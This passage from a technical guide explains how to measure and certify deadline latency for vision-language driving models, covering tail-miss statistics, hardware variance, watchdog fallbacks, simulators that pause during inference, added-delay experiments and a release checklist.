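| Peak memory | Over the whole run, with a check for steady growth |
| Temperature and clock speed | Alongside each run, so that slow runs can be matched to throttling |

The robotics textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) divides the first quantity into sensing, preprocessing, inference, communication and actuator response. A bench test can cover everything up to the brake command, but measuring the brakes' response time requires the car itself.

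Published latencies often cover only part of the system's work. *Unifying Language-Action Understanding and Generation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports 34 ms for the driving model SimLingo, while *ROSE-Drive* (2026) reports an average of 539 ms for the same model on a fast desktop graphics card. The 34 ms figure excludes written reasoning, which probably explains much of the difference.

*ROSE-Drive* also shows why one summary measure of latency isn't enough. Its scheduling software cut the median latency of another model, AutoMoT, from 171 to 107 ms, but the mean rose from 139 to 155 ms. Most steps became faster, while the occasional VLM updates were slow.

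### How many runs a tail claim needs

A test with no missed deadlines doesn't show that the miss rate is zero. If the true rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* runs without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If the true miss rate were higher than 3/n, fewer than one test in 20 would finish without a miss. The table shows how long a test must run at 10 Hz and at 3 Hz, the VLA's rate in the earlier example requirements.

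| Upper bound on miss rate | Runs without a miss | Time at 10 Hz | Time at 3 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 5 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 50 minutes | 2.8 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 8.3 hours | 28 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 83 hours | 278 hours |

One miss raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the test has to be more than 1.5 times as long to support the same claim. Engineers should fix the test's length in advance, because the 95% confidence level no longer holds if they can keep restarting the test until they get a run with no misses.

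Misses in a car usually cluster, because heat or a clash between two schedules affects many runs in a row. If misses come in bursts of ten, the 3/n bound applies to the rate of bursts, and the bound on misses is ten times higher. Showing that at most one run in a million misses then takes 833 hours at 10 Hz, or about five weeks. Ten computers could do it in three and a half days and would also reveal differences between individual chips.

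The log shows whether missed deadlines cluster. If misses were independent and occurred once in 10,000 runs, two in a row would occur about once in 100 million runs, or once in 116 days at 10 Hz. Two consecutive misses in an overnight test are therefore strong evidence of clustering.

Restarts need to be counted separately from runs. If a bad start-up can make two schedules collide for the rest of the drive, a million runs after one good start-up provide no evidence about the next start-up. It takes 300 restarts without a problem to show that fewer than 1% go wrong.

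### How far the slowest run can be from the median

Que, Liu and Yao (2026), in *FALCON*, measured tail latency on several kinds of hardware. They ran ResNet-50, a small image-recognition network, on the same input up to 100,000 times, so any variation in latency came from the computer rather than the scene. The FPGA in the table is a chip whose circuits engineers can configure for one task.

| Hardware | Conditions | Slowest run ÷ median |
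|---|---|---|
| RTX PRO 6000 workstation card | Idle | 1.07 |
| RTX PRO 6000 workstation card | Another program on the GPU | 2.13 |
| RTX 4090 desktop card | Idle | 2.75 |
| Jetson Orin NX | Various power modes and restarts | 1.1 to 4.4 |
| L4 data-centre GPU | No other program on the GPU, shared server | 23.6 |
| Kria KR260 FPGA board | Idle | 1.44 |
| Kria KR260 FPGA board | CPU busy, separate test | 1.78 |

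The Orin result matters most for cars, because the same network's timing on the same module looked almost perfectly steady in some runs and very uneven in others. An assessor who saw only one good run would have wrongly concluded that the timing was reliable. On the FPGA board, giving the program real-time priority made tail latency worse, and the slowest run took up to 4.09 times as long as the median. Reserving CPU cores for the program cut that ratio to 1.08.

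These ratios don't transfer directly to a VLM. An operating system delay of a few milliseconds is large next to one run of ResNet-50 but small next to a 175 ms run of Alpamayo 2 Edge. Throttling, however, slows long and short runs alike.

The model itself can also make latency vary. Que and colleagues compared two networks that map the space around a car, running both on a shared data-centre GPU. OPUS does the same amount of work on every frame, and its slowest run took 1.11 times the median. SparseOcc does more work on some frames than others, and its slowest run took 2.75 times the median. A VLM that writes explanations of varying length is closer to SparseOcc, because its workload also changes from frame to frame. SparseOcc's latency had almost no correlation with the number of objects in the scene, so selecting crowded streets would not have found its slow frames, and testers need to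 replay a wide range of recordings.

### Timing the fallback separately

Que and colleagues also tested a fallback on the FPGA board. To imitate six cameras, they ran ResNet-50 six times per frame, which took a median of 95.5 ms against a deadline of 100 ms. Without a fallback, 0.027% to 0.152% of frames missed the deadline in three tests of 100,000 frames. In a fourth test, started straight after other work on the board, 0.671% missed it, which is another reason to start tests with the computer in different states.

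They then added a watchdog that, when a frame was late, sent out the previous result, shifted to allow for the car's movement and marked as old. Preparing this result took 0.2 ms. In three more tests of 100,000 frames, an output always arrived no more than 10.2 ms after the deadline. Frames missed the deadline 421 times. If those misses were independent, the 3/n rule puts the chance that a missed deadline leads to a delay longer than 10.2 ms below about 0.7%.

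The watchdog used some CPU time. In one test with it running, the network missed its deadline 2.75 times as often as in a comparable test without it. Que and colleagues attribute this to the work done by the watchdog timer. Engineers therefore can't rely on timings taken before the watchdog is added.

A fallback result may arrive on time but still be inaccurate. *FALCON* ran a full mapping network on the board and found that it detected 14.8% of the space occupied by pedestrians when its result was current, but 11.6% when the result was half a second old. The old result misses any pedestrian who first appears in the late frame. Even 14.8% is far too low for a braking system, and the full network takes about 1.3 s per frame, so *FALCON* is useful as evidence about timing but not as a design for a carmaker to use.

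Forcing failures tests a fallback much faster than waiting for them. A VLA that runs at 3 Hz and misses 1 in 10,000 deadlines needs its fallback about once an hour. If the fallback handles all of 300 forced failures, we can be 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time, or at most once in about 93 hours of driving. If it handles all of 30,000, the limit becomes once in about 9,300 hours, and at one failure a second the test takes just over eight hours. The test has to run under full load and heat, because whatever made the model late may also delay the fallback.

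### What one real-vehicle platform timed

In *A Hierarchical Test Platform for Vision Language Model (VLM)-Integrated Real-World Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2025) installed a VLM test system in a Lexus hybrid. They drove the car on a closed track and in a car park, where testers can repeat the same scene and stage near-crashes with dummy pedestrians. The VLM chose among pre-recorded paths, such as overtaking or following, and adjusted the controller's settings.

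The paper reports a latency of less than 20 ms, but that figure covers only the software around the VLM. The researchers timed eight modules:

| Module | Average | Slowest |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the prompt | 5.84 ms | 17.77 ms |
| Collecting camera results | 5.71 ms | 11.76 ms |
| Adjusting the controller | 0.88 ms | 6.52 ms |
| Selecting the manoeuvre | 0.69 ms | 5.51 ms |
| Reading the car's position | 0.68 ms | 4.75 ms |
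| Collecting planned paths | 0.59 ms | 7.23 ms |
| Processing speech (per word) | 0.24 ms | 3.12 ms |
| Converting the VLM's answer | 0.002 ms | 0.03 ms |

Even if all eight ran one after another at their slowest, they would take 57 ms, so the platform adds little delay. The VLM, GPT-4, ran in the cloud, and the car sent it a request every three seconds over a mobile connection. At 50 km/h, the speed in one of the motorway tests, the car travels 42 m between requests. The paper doesn't give GPT-4's response time, and its timings also leave out the cameras, brakes and steering. The platform shows how to connect a VLM to a real car and test its decisions repeatably, but it provides no evidence that a VLM can meet a deadline on the car's own computer.

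### Why open-loop error misses the harm from delay

In an open-loop test, the model plans a path from a recorded frame, and the software compares it with the path the human driver took. The recording doesn't change while the model runs, so a model that takes two seconds gets the same score as one that produces the same path in a tenth of a second. Testers could penalise a late path by comparing only the part that remains when the model finishes, but the error from one late path would still have no effect on the next frame.

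*SWIFT* provides a rough measure of what open-loop testing misses. Its planner combines current camera images with background information that is at least a second old. Removing the current images lowered its score on NAVSIM, an open-loop benchmark, by only 1.7 to 3.1 points from about 91. On Bench2Drive, where the model drives in a simulator, the same change lowered the score by 10.8 points from 80, and success in emergency-braking scenes fell from 88% to 62%. The two benchmarks use different scenes and scoring, so the drops aren't strictly comparable, but the open-loop result gave little indication of the loss in braking.

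### Simulators that pause while the model runs

A closed-loop simulator can also hide delay. Bench2Drive runs 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator's synchronous mode. In this mode, according to CARLA's *Configuring the simulation*, the simulator halts at each frame until a control message arrives. A pedestrian in the road therefore stays still however long the model takes to run.

The system in *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2026) took 58 ms per step, longer than the simulator's 50 ms step. Because the simulator waited for it, the simulated car still received a new command at every step, or 20 per simulated second. In real time, the system could produce only about 17 per second. The difference between simulated and real-time driving is larger for slow models. On Bench2Drive, one version of LinkVLA, the model in *Unifying Language-Action Understanding and Generation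 for Autonomous Driving*, scored 90.7 with a latency of 361 ms, while SimLingo scored 85.1 at 34 ms. The simulator waited for both, so the scores don't show which would drive better in real time.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm*, modified the simulator to account for each model's running time. The modified simulator times each run and makes the car repeat its last command for the corresponding number of 50 ms steps. It rounds down, so a 130 ms run counts as two steps and the remaining 30 ms is ignored. This change separated two driving networks that had scored about the same under the standard rules. VAD, which averaged 9.5 runs a second on a desktop card, fell from 42.4 to 31.9. TCP, a lighter network that ran 20 times a second, scored 42.6, about the same as before.

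It is less clear how AlpaSim, the simulator behind many of the results for Alpamayo and its rivals, handles inference time. NVIDIA's page for the public *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026) lists a capability score and a safety score but no latency rule, though the full rules are in a separate guide. NVIDIA's overview of Alpamayo describes how AlpaSim spreads its work over several GPUs but also gives no rule for slow models. In the FlashDrive tests, Li and colleagues cut the time per simulation step from 1,150 to 463 ms. They presented this, separately from driving quality, as a way to run more tests on the same computers. An assessor shouldn't count a published AlpaSim result as evidence of real-time driving unless it specifies how the simulator applied latency.

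Engineers can check any simulator by adding a one-second pause to the model's code and repeating the test. If the scores don't change, the simulator doesn't account for inference time.

### Driving with added delay

*SWIFT* delayed its model's commands on Bench2Drive while the scene kept moving. The delay also set the time between decisions. The driving score combines distance completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations.

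| Added delay | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 80.3 | 56.4% |
| 100 ms | 75.6 | 52.1% |
| 500 ms | 50.2 | 16.7% |
| 1,000 ms | 11.3 | 0.9% |

The planner took 110 ms per decision on a data-centre GPU, so the score in the second row is closer to its real-time performance than the headline score of 80.3.

Ji and colleagues found a much weaker effect with UniAD, an older driving network. Its score rose only from 32.9 at one run a second to 39.5 at 20 runs a second. UniAD drove badly at every rate, so its score had less room to fall. The scores also varied by about two points between neighbouring rates, which makes small differences unreliable. The two studies suggest that no general figure exists for the harm from a given delay, so carmakers have to measure it for their own model and controller.

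Uneven delay may hurt performance more than the average delay suggests. UniAD scored 33.5 at a steady two runs a second but 30.7 with its real, varying latency, even though it then averaged 2.3 runs a second. Ji and colleagues traced many of the slow runs to a collision-avoidance step that takes over 150 ms and starts only when the network predicts an obstacle, so the model was slowest when the car most needed a new plan. Removing the module that triggers this step raised the score by 17%.

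An overall score can also hide the effect of delay. Li, Gong and colleagues ran their planner at 10 and 20 commands a second. At the higher rate, the car completed 94% of its route instead of 82%, and red-light violations fell from 10.4 to 6.9 per kilometre. But the driving score barely changed, from 34.0 to 32.9, because the car picked up more penalties as it got further. The result at 10 commands a second comes from a single run, but testers should still report collisions, violations and completion separately.

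A good delay test uses latencies measured on the car's own computer, not on the server that runs the simulator. *Roboclock* (2026), a robotics benchmark, describes a suitable method. The simulator saves the scene and pauses while the model runs. It then restores the scene and moves it forward under the previous commands for the measured inference time, plus a fixed delay for the control interface, so the result doesn't depend on how fast the simulator runs. For a car, engineers could record the latency for every frame on a test bench and replay each latency with the scene that produced it, so that difficult scenes keep their longer delays.

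Simulating camera images for thousands of delay settings would take a long time. The simulator in *Slow Brain, Fast Planner* models only the robot's motion and a path to follow, without images or a physics engine, and can run hundreds of drives in minutes. A similar tool for cars could find the delays at which control breaks down, and engineers could then test those delays with simulated camera images.

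### Acceptance checklist

The limits below come from the earlier example requirements for a VLA planning at motorway speed, and are illustrative.

| Check | Evidence needed to pass | Evidence that should block release |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Production computer, software and power mode | Results only from a development kit, a desktop card or an otherwise idle chip |
| Deadline | Miss rate below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, hot and fully loaded | A higher bound in any condition the car may meet |
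| Clustering | Every run of misses has a known cause and ends within the set limit | Misses that continue until the car has no valid plan |
| Start-up | 300 restarts with normal timing | Any start-up that leaves the model repeatedly late |
| Fallback | On time after every forced failure, under full load | One late or missing fallback, until engineers have fixed the cause and repeated the test |
| Memory | Stable peak with room to spare | Steady growth or an out-of-memory error |
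| Heat | Deadline met at the lowest clock speed, or the car slows down first | Throttling that the supervisor doesn't detect |
| Driving | Closed-loop tests with latencies from the car's computer | Only open-loop scores, or scores from a simulator that pauses |
| Accuracy | The final quantized and pruned model handles the same hazards as the original | New collisions or missed hazards, even with an unchanged average score |

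A car that fails the deadline check at motorway speed could still go on sale without a rebuilt model, because the deadline is looser at lower speeds. Its software would have to enforce a lower speed limit, and the car would have to pass the same tests at that limit. A fallback that sometimes fails to start, or missed deadlines that nobody can explain, should block release at any speed. Engineers also have to repeat the timing tests after an update to the model, the inference software or any program that shares the model's GPU or memory.
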